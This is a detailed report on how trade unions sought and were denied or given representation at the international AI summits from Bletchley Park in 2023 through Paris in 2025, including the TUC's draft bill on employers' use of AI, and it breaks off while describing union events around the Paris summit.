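# Trade unions and worker representation at the international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

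## Bletchley Park, 2023: unions left off the guest list

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the others were in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Ministers, heads of AI companies and researchers attend, along with some charities, campaign groups and other civil society organisations. The summits make no law, but governments use them to agree joint statements and win voluntary promises from companies. Trade unions have argued since the first summit that workers should have a part in these negotiations.

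Unions mostly act on such matters through federations. The British one is the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions had 5.5 million members in 2023. Its American counterpart is the AFL-CIO. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents national federations to EU institutions, and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) brings them together worldwide. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* put the AFL-CIO at 12.5 million workers in 2023, the ETUC at 45 million and the ITUC at 191 million in 167 countries and territories. The AFL-CIO has since reported nearly 15 million. These totals overlap because national federations belong to the larger bodies. UNI Global Union groups unions by industry instead of by country. Its members work in services, including technology, finance, retail and the media.

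Unions have a formal vote in the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, under a system called tripartism, in which unions and employers vote alongside governments. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes separately, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government on a labour treaty. Many European countries practise a looser form of representation called social dialogue, in which unions, employers and often governments negotiate or consult before a decision. At the AI summits, the host government draws up the guest list, and unions have no right to attend.

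Four tests, applied to every summit in the same way, show how close labour came to a real role:

1. Invitation: did the host invite a union body?
2. Platform: did a union leader speak on the official programme?
3. Text: do the agreed documents mention workers or unions?
4. Standing role: did unions help with the drafting, or gain a lasting place in the process?

The standing role is by far the hardest of the four to win, and the only one that resembles tripartism. A host can grant the other three without giving up much.

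### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC coordinated it with two British campaign groups: Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. According to the TUC's release that day, the AFL-CIO, ETUC, ITUC and UNI Global Union signed. Computer Weekly reported that Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists were among the British signatories. Usdaw, the shopworkers' union, also signed, and in *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023) it presented the letter to its members as a call for workers' representation.

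The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also objected to its focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and on the "remote 'existential risks'" that such models might one day pose to humanity. They added that the companies that built these systems were now seeking to shape the rules. Sunak had explained the focus on existential risk four days earlier. Computer Weekly reported that he thought people did not need to worry about it yet, but that governments had to study it because it would be so serious if it came about.

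The signatories contrasted the remote risks with harms already under way, listing a workplace harm first, "being fired from your job by algorithm". They then listed unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They asked that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work to follow.

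The demand for an equal seat was vague. The word "union" does not appear in the letter, and the signatories proposed no vote, quota or committee to put the demand into practice. They were a coalition, and human rights groups and academics had little reason to ask for tripartism. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) argued on behalf of Connected by Data for a rethink of AI policy-making at home and abroad, again with a range of communities in mind. Union leaders argued for workers' representation in their own statements. Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the TUC, called it "hugely disappointing" that unions and wider civil society had no proper representation, when AI was already helping to decide "how we're hired and who gets fired". She said the future of AI should not be a matter for "tech bros and politicians" alone. Christy Hoffman,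 general secretary of UNI Global Union, used the word "shameful" in her union's statement and said that workers needed to be at the table "from day one".

### Who was on the list

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), supports the unions' account. Besides the host, it names 27 governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 industry organisations and seven multilateral bodies. None of the 120 is a trade union or a federation of unions. The ILO is also missing, although UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, United Nations agencies of the same rank, are listed. Industry, by contrast, was represented by collective bodies as well as individual firms. The list includes techUK, the trade association of British technology companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up together.

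Civil society fared better than the letter might suggest. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the large technology companies, both signed it, and the government's list includes the Mozilla Foundation and AI Now. It also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work largely on harms that AI does today. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International signed the letter but are not on the list. "Selective and limited" is therefore a fair description for campaign groups but too mild for unions, since the government selected no unions at all.

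Bletchley fails the invitation test outright and also fails the platform test. The first day consisted of eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of the discussions list the chairs as three ministers, the British government's chief scientific adviser and four people from research or policy organisations.

The UK government's summary of its "pre-Summit engagement", *AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention unions. Officials counted 24 events on what they called the road to the summit. The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and, from business, techUK and the Founders Forum. Chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks had their own roundtables. The summary has one sentence on the risk to jobs, which records concern among the public and in some sectors, such as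 the creative industries, that even safely deployed AI "could impact jobs and employment prospects". No event in the summary was for unions, though a union official may have been in one of the audiences, since hundreds of people took part and the document does not list them.

Unions were heard that week at events around the summit. The three coordinators of the letter had places at a forum in London on 31 October. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) describes a conference at which a representative of the Communication Workers Union said software meant more deliveries per shift for postal workers, with no more pay. The institute noted that work was not on the summit's formal agenda, though Sunak said in his closing remarks that people should see AI as a "co-pilot" more than as a replacement for someone's job.

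### The organisers' case

Before the summit, Matt Clifford, a technology investor appointed by Sunak as one of his two representatives for it, defended the limited guest list on practical grounds. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported his explanation that Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Companies would qualify only if they were "building the most powerful models".

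Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, made much the same argument about a different group in the House of Commons on 9 November. Kevin Brennan, a Labour member, had asked why the government had excluded the creative industries. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a copy of the official record, she replied that the summit lasted two days and dealt with frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She added that the creative industries had had several roundtables beforehand, which ministers had attended. The official summary of the 24 events shows nothing equivalent for unions.

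The small size of the house explains why the guest list was short better than it explains who was on it. Sony, Salesforce and the security firm Trail of Bits were all listed, though none was a leading builder of frontier models, so the organisers had evidently relaxed Clifford's criterion by the end. They could have given one place to the TUC or the ITUC and still kept the meeting small.

A better defence is that unions had little special knowledge to offer a summit limited to questions such as whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. But Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, did not defend so narrow a summit when they appeared before members of Parliament on 8 November. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Mian said that critics had "massively oversold" the division between civil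 society groups worried about present harms and technical organisations worried about existential ones, and that the groups on the published list did not all fall on one side. Clifford rejected the contrast between short-term and long-term risk, saying that far more powerful models were due within a year, and he counted bias and discrimination as safety questions.

His example was a demonstration that staff of the government's new AI Safety Institute had given at the start of one of the roundtables. They altered the cues a model received about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested that the user was working class.

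This evidence partly answers the complaint about the summit's subject. The letter overstated the focus on remote catastrophe, since the chairs' summaries show that one roundtable dealt with the effects of frontier AI on democracy, civil rights and equality, including equality of economic opportunity. But the same evidence weakens the defence of the guest list. Once the agenda included the spread of AI through "all our social and economic processes", as Clifford put it, the people who represent employees had an obvious claim to attend. The participants in that roundtable themselves concluded that governments should include a wide cross-section of citizens, yet the chairs' summaries don't mention workers or unions. Clifford also told the committee that there was a broad range of views on whether "particular and unequal economic impact" is a safety issue at all, a large question that he said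 was still open and on which unions would have had a good deal to say.

### What the unions thought of frontier risk

Some union leaders came close to dismissing long-term danger, though the letter itself did not. Davenport's *EXCLUSIVE INTERVIEW* quotes Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of Prospect, a union for professionals and specialists, who called apocalyptic visions of AI "a convenient way for overlooking the very real impacts of everyday AI" and accused the government of a deliberate strategy to ignore the nature of work. He had a case that work was being overlooked, but he offered no evidence that the government intended this, and the demonstration on social class counts against that claim.

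The TUC was more careful. Mary Towers, its policy officer for employment rights, told the Royal Academy of Engineering before the summit that the risks of artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at most kinds of task, were "worthy of consideration and attention", as long as governments did not overlook immediate risks for the sake of future ones. Bell also spoke on the opening day of a missed chance to discuss "both the immediate and long-term threats AI poses". The letter's signatories had gone further, arguing that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones. That is plausible for some measures, such as making employers or developers disclose what a system does, but it is much less clear that rules on dismissal would help contain a model that escapes human control.

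On the question of relevance, Towers said that workers are the "true experts on their roles" and that they experience effects of AI systems that outsiders cannot easily see, such as faster work, poorer health and unfair treatment. She wanted workers to have a say while developers build AI, when employers buy it and once it is in use, and she pointed to the agreement that the Writers Guild of America had just won, which gave screenwriters some control over when studios use AI. She seemed resigned to missing Bletchley, but hoped the participants would at least commit to including a range of voices at later meetings.

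### The American comparison

The TUC had set up its own AI taskforce in September. In a *TUC* (2024) release the following February, its general secretary, Paul Nowak, said America had put unions "at the heart of AI policy-making", while in Britain they "have been marginalised".

The American record for 2023 largely supports him. The White House (2023) published the names of the 11 union representatives who met officials for a listening session on AI on 30 June, including those from the Teamsters, the United Auto Workers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (White House, 2023) shows that Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, was one of ten leaders who met Kamala Harris two weeks later. The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology was also there, and her organisation was later on the Bletchley list, but the AFL-CIO was not.

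In September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed forum on AI. Fortune (2023) reported that labour leaders took part alongside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that the heads of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild of America West were due to address the senators. According to The Washington Times (2023), Schumer scheduled another forum with labour leaders for 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened.

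President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the date of the open letter, and thanked labour leaders among his guests (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). The order contains the unions' phrase almost word for word: "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Biden also told federal agencies to consider the views of labour unions, industry, academics and others "as feasible". In a release reprinted by FE News on 1 November, *UK risks becoming an "international outlier" in failing to regulate AI*, the TUC contrasted the order and the European Union's coming AI law with Sunak's promise not to rush into regulation.

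The comparison has limits. American unions were consulted but had no vote or veto, and Schumer's forum was as closed to the public as Bletchley was. The Washington Times attributed the outreach to Democrats' wish for union support. President Donald Trump later rescinded the order, as NELP's *Worker Policy Watch* noted. Nowak was also comparing domestic policy-making with an international meeting. The closer British parallel is the series of 24 events before the summit, where the government had no foreign guests to accommodate and as much time as it wanted, but unions had no visible part in those either.

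### The Declaration

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed one main text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The word "employment" appears once, between housing and transport in a list of areas of daily life where AI is already in use. The signatories add that AI poses significant risks in those areas, which implicitly acknowledges risks at work. The declaration uses the word "inclusive" six times but does not mention workers, jobs or trade unions. Its list of those who must cooperate on safety consists of nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia.

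It got nothing on the standing role. Governments negotiated the Declaration. They assigned the lasting work, a report on the state of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to a panel of experts whom the 28 countries would nominate. Clifford expected the experts to be largely academics. The nearest thing to the commitment Towers had hoped for is a line in which the governments say that countries working together should try to bring in "a broad range of partners as appropriate". The next hosts would decide what was appropriate, beginning with South Korea six months later.

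## The TUC's draft employment law and the Seoul summit, 2024

In April 2024 the TUC published the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill (the TUC bill), a draft statute on how British employers may use AI to hire, manage and dismiss people. The taskforce behind the bill grew out of a four-year TUC project on AI at work. It first met on 21 September 2023, more than five weeks before the open letter, so the bill was not a response to the unions' exclusion from Bletchley Park.

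An earlier attempt at such a law began on 17 May 2023, when Mick Whitley, a Labour member of Parliament, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill based on the TUC's manifesto on AI. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), he wanted a duty on employers to consult staff and unions before bringing in AI, a right to human review of high-risk decisions, a right to disconnect from work, and a rule that employers must disprove discrimination by an algorithm. The House agreed without a vote, which did not commit it to supporting the bill. Whitley said he was realistic about the bill's chances, and it never became law. The TUC bill includes all four proposals, and the TUC's *The AI Bill project* lists his bill as one of its inspirations.

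After Bletchley, the TUC began to present its exclusion from the summit alongside its complaint about the lack of new AI laws. In a February 2024 release responding to the government's latest plans for regulating AI, Paul Nowak accused ministers of avoiding the issue by refusing to legislate, and demanded a "seat at the table" for working people. The TUC promised the bill for later that year and noted that unions "were excluded from Rishi Sunak's AI summit". Both complaints rest on the idea that people should have a say over a technology before others impose it on them. Nowak did not claim that an employment law would get unions into a summit, and nothing in the bill would have done so.

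### Who wrote it

Two barristers, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, drafted the text. An advisory committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024 and commented on each version. Kate Bell of the TUC chaired it with Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge University. Its members came from five unions, universities, several political parties, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. techUK, the technology companies' trade association, also took part, as it had at Bletchley. The TUC said that the policy was its own and that committee members had not necessarily endorsed it.

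At the launch, Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter, said that the debate on AI safety had to get beyond "woolly ideas". Computer Weekly also carried a claim that nobody had previously done "the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation". That was slightly unfair to Whitley, but the bill is far more exact than the letter.

### What counts as high-risk

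Most of the bill depends on the term "high-risk decision-making". Allen and Masters, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, define decision-making as any decision about employees, workers or jobseekers that an employer makes with an AI system or with its support. The decision is high-risk if it has the "capacity or potential" to produce legal effects for the person, or "other similarly significant effects". A schedule lists decisions that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. The law firm Linklaters, in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*, gives disciplinary matters, dismissal and assessments of capability as examples. The risk here is to a person's job or rights, whereas the debate about Bletchley focused mainly on catastrophic risks.

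People in Britain already have some protection against automated decisions, including a right to ask for human intervention. But the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, explains that these safeguards cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. They don't apply when a manager gives real thought to a recommendation from software and then follows it. The word "support" in the TUC bill would extend its coverage to that manager's decision.

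### A warehouse cuts jobs

An invented case helps explain the main duties. Suppose a distribution company that recognises a union wants to cut 40 of the 400 jobs in a warehouse. Its software learns from scanner records, error rates and absences, and ranks staff by predicted performance. Managers plan to check the list and dismiss the 40 people at the bottom.

The bill applies because the software supports a decision to end people's employment. A spreadsheet that added up points by a fixed formula might not be covered, since the bill's definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Before using the ranking, the company must complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. This must describe the system, the suppliers and data behind it, and the logic of the ranking. It must also assess the risks to people's rights under health and safety, equality, human rights and data protection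 law, and set out what the company will do about them. An honest assessment would have to address how pregnancy or disability affects scan rates and absences.

At least a month before the ranking takes effect, the company must consult both the staff and their union. It must share the assessment with the staff, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change whatever is harmful. It must also give the union's representatives written details and consult them "with a view to reaching agreement", a duty the TUC modelled on existing collective redundancy law. If there is no recognised union, employee representatives take its place. If the company keeps using the system, it must repeat the assessment and both consultations every 12 months. A company that has consulted properly can go ahead over the union's objections.

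The union can also demand the data about its members that the company feeds into the system, going back up to a year. The company must make the data anonymous unless the members agree otherwise in writing. The union could use the data to check whether some groups of staff score worse than others. But the company has two months to hand it over and only has to consult for one, so the data could easily arrive after the dismissals. The register of AI systems that employers would have to keep for staff and job applicants has a similar weakness, because the company has three months from first use to fill it in.

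Suppose a packer is among the 40. She has three months to ask for a written explanation of how the decision affects her personally, and the company must provide it free within 28 days. She has six months to ask that a trained person with the power to change the decision reconsider it, and the company again has 28 days. Neither request delays her dismissal. She would be wise to ask for the explanation first, because an employer that has already reconsidered a decision no longer has to explain it.

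If she goes to an employment tribunal, the company bears most of the burden of proof. It must show that it carried out its duties on assessment, consultation, explanation and review. If she argues that the ranking discriminated against her, the company must prove otherwise. It has a defence if it neither built nor modified the software, audited it for discrimination at each stage of the supply chain, and put safeguards in place. It loses that defence if it bought the software for another purpose, such as planning shifts, and later used it to choose whom to dismiss.

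Her dismissal would be automatically unfair if the principal reason for it was "unfair reliance" on the system, and the company would have to show that its reliance was fair. The draft looks weakest here, at least for this case, because it does not address the argument that a company cutting jobs could make: that the principal reason was redundancy and the software was only used to choose who would go. Casual staff who are "workers" in law but not employees would have the rights to explanation and review but not the dismissal protection.

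The tribunal could declare a breach, award compensation and recommend changes. It could award more compensation if the company culpably failed to make those changes, but it could not order the company to stop using the software.

### Support and objections

Two of the bill's rights lie outside this case. The first would stop employers from using technology that infers emotions from biometric data, such as facial images, to make high-risk decisions to a person's detriment. The second, a right to disconnect, would stop them from requiring employees to work or answer messages outside normal hours, except in an emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. CMS's *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, another law firm's commentary, called the right to disconnect "slightly incongruous" in a bill on AI. The TUC included it out of concern that AI can intensify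 work. That concern is fair, but the right would apply whether or not the employer used any AI.

With the bill the TUC published a YouGov poll of 2,324 British adults, taken online on 4 and 5 April 2024. YouGov put the questions about work only to the 1,451 who had jobs, and all four results come from that group:

| View | Share of 1,451 working adults |
|---|---|
| Employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI | 69% |
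| Oppose AI in performance management and bonus decisions | 71% |
| Oppose AI in hiring decisions | 77% |
| Oppose AI in firing decisions | 86% |

The first figure directly supports one of the bill's main duties. The other three are harder to use as support, because the bill would let employers do all of these things under certain conditions. On dismissal, most working people seem to want something stricter than the TUC proposed.

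In its launch announcement, the TUC described the bill as "ready to go" and said that it met the standards of British law-making, but the draft still needed corrections. The maximum awards are left as "£xx", and the passage on complaints refers to sections 198A and 198B, although the duty to consult unions is in a new section 198C. Parliamentary drafters could fix these errors quickly. Linklaters raised a more substantial point about enforcement. An employer that breaks the European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the TUC bill, it would face a tribunal claim for whatever compensation seemed just. Linklaters still considered the bill a "ready-made framework" for later legislation.

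Employers' likely objections are mostly about time and cost. The government set them out in its 2026 paper, when it considered a similar duty to consult. Firms often bring in software gradually, through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when the duty begins, and repeated consultation could become unworkable for both managers and staff representatives. Small firms may have nobody with the expertise to run a consultation. The TUC had partly foreseen this, since its bill would let ministers exempt firms with fewer than 10 employees from many of the duties, though a firm with 30 would not qualify.

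The bill regulates only employers' use of AI in Great Britain. It would give unions no role in international talks, including the AI summits, or in testing frontier models. The closest it comes to giving them a standing role is a clause requiring the equality regulator to consult the TUC, among other bodies, every two years on its guidance about AI and discrimination.

### What Labour did with it

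Labour came to power in July 2024 with a narrower promise. Its Plan to Make Work Pay had promised that, "at a minimum", proposals to introduce surveillance technology would be subject to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives. A minister, Lord Leong, repeated the commitment in September 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2025). But the government left it out of its main labour law, the Employment Rights Act 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Workplace surveillance technologies*).

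The government opened a consultation on the subject on 8 July 2026, which Littler's *UK government consults on workplace monitoring technologies* described as the first significant step towards keeping Labour's promises on AI at work. Ministers offered three options:

- a statutory code of practice, which would create no new right to sue but would let tribunals adjust compensation by up to 25% in existing kinds of claim
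- a legal duty to consult and negotiate
- guidance without legal force

Of the options, the duty to consult and negotiate is closest to the TUC bill. Employers would have to seek agreement but would not have to reach it. The government's definition of monitoring technology is wide enough to cover the warehouse software, as well as simpler tools that use no AI. As outlined, the duty would not give workers a new right to a personal explanation or give unions access to data. The government stated no preference between the options and called doing nothing "a legitimate outcome", a clear retreat from the earlier "at a minimum".

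The TUC replied on 28 September, two days before the deadline. Its *Make Work Pay* response, written by Isabella Rhodes and by Cantwell-Corn, who now leads the TUC's work on AI, quoted the original promise back to the government. It also cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of Prospect, more than 70% of whom had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The government had apparently published no response by early December 2026. In November 2026, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) reported that TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm, still found workers "often excluded" from discussions about AI.

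In August 2025 the TUC published a five-point strategy that included the bill as one part. It still asked the government to legislate the bill's provisions in its evidence to a Commons committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), so the strategy extends the bill rather than replacing it. The additions include a legal right to bargain over new technology and, in firms with more than 250 employees, a third of board seats for directors elected by workers. The TUC also wants workers to help govern the public bodies that fund research, such as UK Research and Innovation. This last demand goes beyond anything in the bill because it concerns which AI gets developed as well as how employers use it, but it still concerns only British institutions.

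No government has taken up the bill, but the strategy has had one success. According to the TUC (2026), the chancellor restored the Union Learning Fund, a workplace training scheme that the Conservatives had scrapped, on 28 September 2026. The TUC had asked for it partly to teach AI skills.

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, less than five weeks after the TUC launched its bill. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes it as a "mini summit", held partly online, alongside a conference called the AI Global Forum with mostly the same participants.

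No union appears to have been invited to the Seoul summit. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the published list of participants, names nine academic and civil society bodies and 18 from industry, including Amazon, xAI and, again, the Frontier Model Forum. It names no unions, and the ILO is again missing. The list is incomplete, since it omits eight countries whose ministers signed one of the summit's statements, but it would be odd if unions were the only organisations it left out. Academic and civil society organisations had slightly outnumbered industry at Bletchley, but in Seoul there were half as many of them as industry bodies, so the smaller format reduced their presence far more than industry's.

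The platform test gives the same result, with a little less certainty. Besides the summit sessions, there were panels at the forum. In *Opening Remarks*, the foreign minister, Cho (2024), welcomed forum speakers with a wide range of backgrounds, but no union leader appears to have been among them.

This is hard to reconcile with what the governments signed. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed "the importance of active multi-stakeholder collaboration" among governments, the private sector, academia and civil society. They also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing AI. That promise was firmer than Bletchley's, which was qualified by "as appropriate". But unions could be included only as part of civil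 society, the group the hosts had cut most.

On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed a separate statement that went slightly further on workers than the Bletchley Declaration. They said they would support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to raise productivity and "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety". They also welcomed efforts to retrain the workforce as "confident users and developers of AI". But the statement gave workers no say in their training or protection. It did not mention unions or possible job losses, although Asia Business Daily reported that the session had covered AI's potential side effects on employment.

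The main protest came from Korean campaigners. Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범* (2024), a joint statement issued by six organisations on 20 May, called for robust international rules to protect people's safety and human rights from AI. The signatories included the progressive lawyers' association Minbyun, the digital rights group Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They complained that the hosts had not invited groups critical of the Korean government's AI policies to a summit with "inclusion" as one of its themes, and asked for an open forum in place of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

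None of the six was a union, though one, a campaign against healthcare privatisation, may have had unions among its members. The statement does not mention workers. There seems to have been no separate union protest, and nothing on the scale of the letter before the Bletchley summit.

The Seoul summit again gave unions no standing role. Leaders agreed to build a network of institutes for the science of AI safety, and ministers planned to work with "the private sector, civil society and academia" to determine when the risks of frontier models become severe. South Korea later set up a consultation body that includes unions, but this was a domestic step outside the summit's agreements.

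## Paris, 2025: union leaders on the programme

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from business and civil society at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. With an event that large, lack of room could not justify excluding unions this time. The agenda was also wider. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists five strands of preparatory work: the future of work, global governance, innovation and culture, AI in the public interest, and trust. Safety, the declared subject at Bletchley, was now part of the strand on trust.

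The shift that helped unions set back people worried about catastrophic risk. Milmo (2025) reported in *'Engine of inequality'* that Max Tegmark, a scientist who had called for a pause in building powerful AI systems, thought Paris was partly undoing the promising work begun at Bletchley.

### Who prepared the strand on work

Sana de Courcelles, one of five envoys working with President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, ran the strand on the future of work. The AI Action Summit press kit describes a group of almost 40 representatives of governments, businesses, universities and "international social partners". That is the usual European term for unions and employers' associations, so the group presumably included some union bodies, though the kit names none. Though small, the group had a stated aim that a union could have chosen, socially responsible AI "through sustained social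 dialogue". More than 700 people worked on the five strands from the summer of 2024, over 200 of them on public interest AI alone.

French unions were less satisfied. In a paper written for the summit, the CGT (2025), one of the country's main union confederations, acknowledged that it had been asked for a contribution but "strongly" regretted that nobody had formally approached it, the other French unions, the ETUC or the ITUC. The CGT seems to have felt that being asked for a paper did not amount to being consulted. Both accounts could be true, since a few international union officials could have joined the group without the organisers consulting their confederations.

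French unions also had an indirect route to the summit through the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly where they sit with employers and associations. On 14 January, CESE adopted *Pour une IA au service de l'intérêt général* (2025), an opinion on AI in the public interest, by 99 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. The council presented it as civil society's contribution to the summit.

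### What the union speakers asked for

Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union spoke on the main stage on 10 February, in a panel called "Harnessing AI for the Future of Work". De Courcelles moderated the panel. *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the other speakers as the chief executives of Airbus and the staffing company Adecco, and Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the ILO. The ILO had not been on the guest list at either earlier summit.

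Hoffman said that, even by modest projections, AI would displace many millions of people within five years, though UNI gave no source for those projections. She said workers did not trust employers to include them in decisions about AI, keep their jobs safe or train them. She called for ground rules "hammered out through social dialogue and bargaining", and pointed out that unions had long negotiated over new technology. She warned that without representation, productivity gains could turn AI into "yet another engine of inequality". UNI summed up her demands as collective bargaining, consultation and transparency about technology at work, and described her as "one of the few Summit participants speaking directly on behalf of workers".

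Eric Manzi, deputy general secretary of the ITUC, had his listed place elsewhere. The labour ministry held a conference in its own building on the same day, "on the occasion of" the summit, and French Labour Ministry's *L’IA & le monde du travail* (2025), the programme, puts him on a half-hour panel with the labour minister, Houngbo and the head of the International Organisation of Employers. Manzi said that the change was inevitable but its results were not, and that trade unions were "crucial" to managing it. The ITUC's release, carried in Scoop's *AI Action Summit*, sets out three demands:

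- Workers and their unions must be involved in deciding how employers introduce and use AI.
- Nobody may use AI to undermine fundamental rights, including freedom of association and the right to organise.
- Algorithms must not replace human oversight, especially where they affect employment, wages and working conditions.

Ahead of the ILO's conference that June, the ITUC was also pressing for a binding ILO convention on work arranged through digital platforms. This was the only one of these demands aimed at a body where unions have a vote.

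Unions had more room to speak at the labour ministry than at the Grand Palais. Late in the afternoon, the ETUC and five French confederations shared an 80-minute session with employers' associations. The minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, emphasised speed. Brussels Signal's *French labour minister calls for speedy AI integration in business* (2025) quotes her as saying the day before that "the real risk with AI is missing the opportunity". She said only a quarter of French companies used AI, and suggested that firms first delegate tasks to it, then rethink how they structure jobs, then use it more widely. Unions wanted to negotiate before firms took the first of those steps. The CGT's list of safeguards included training, protection from algorithmic surveillance, a part in developing the systems, and a right to refuse an AI's instructions while proposing an alternative.

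Hoffman and Manzi were mostly concerned with people whose employers adopt AI, but Sonia Kgomo spoke for workers who help to make it, often for subcontractors. She had moderated Facebook content in Kenya and was now an organiser with African Tech Workers Rising, a project backed by UNI Global Union. The federation's *We're the unseen force behind AI* describes days of eight to ten hours spent labelling data or checking disturbing material at "breakneck speed". Kgomo's group demanded living wages, safe working conditions and union representation. It also wanted to hold technology companies accountable, because bargaining with a subcontractor may achieve little if a technology company sets the price and pace of the work.

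Kgomo came to the summit by an unusual route, through the union drive. Paris Peace Forum's *Africa Tech Workers Rising, Kenya* (2025) lists the drive as an AI Action Summit project, apparently one of about 50 that the forum chose through an open call for AI in the public interest. Kgomo does not seem to have expected much from the governments present. In *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, published in the Guardian the day after the summit closed, she asked readers to press politicians to regulate the technology companies, but added, "Change will not come from above – it will come from us."

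### Outside the Grand Palais

While Hoffman was arguing for negotiated AI, other trade unionists met less than a kilometre away to describe what AI was already doing to their jobs. The philosopher Éric Sadin conceived this "counter-summit", held at the Théâtre de la Concorde, and organised it with the SNJ, the national journalists' union. Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of artists' and authors' unions, announced its support that day.

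VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports several of the speeches. Sandrine Larizza, of the CGT at the public employment service, France Travail, said managers had used AI to make staff work faster while cutting their numbers and meeting fewer of the public's needs. She said generative AI now answered emails from unemployed people in place of an official. Marie Vairon, general secretary of the postal union Sud PTT, said about 40 AI projects were being tested with postal workers. She called the results of a scheduling tool inconclusive. She also worried that the postal bank, whose chatbot already handled some 300,000 calls a month, would next use AI to coach its advisers. As reported, neither speaker said how many jobs had been lost, but both described particular systems in use, which the speeches on the main stage did not. Stéphanie de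 Vanssay, of the teachers' union UNSA, was less hostile to the technology. She said that students were using AI "whether we like it or not" and that it was urgent to explain how and why to use it.

Some organisations took part in both the labour ministry's programme and events outside it. Agathe Le Berder of the CGT's section for engineers and managers was on the ministry's programme the same afternoon that Larizza addressed the counter-summit. Force Ouvrière (FO), another confederation, spoke at the ministry and held its own AI day that week for about a hundred members. In *Face à l'intelligence artificielle, faisons preuve d'intelligence collective !* (2025), the editorial in its magazine L'inFO militante, FO said the question was no longer whether to be for or against AI.

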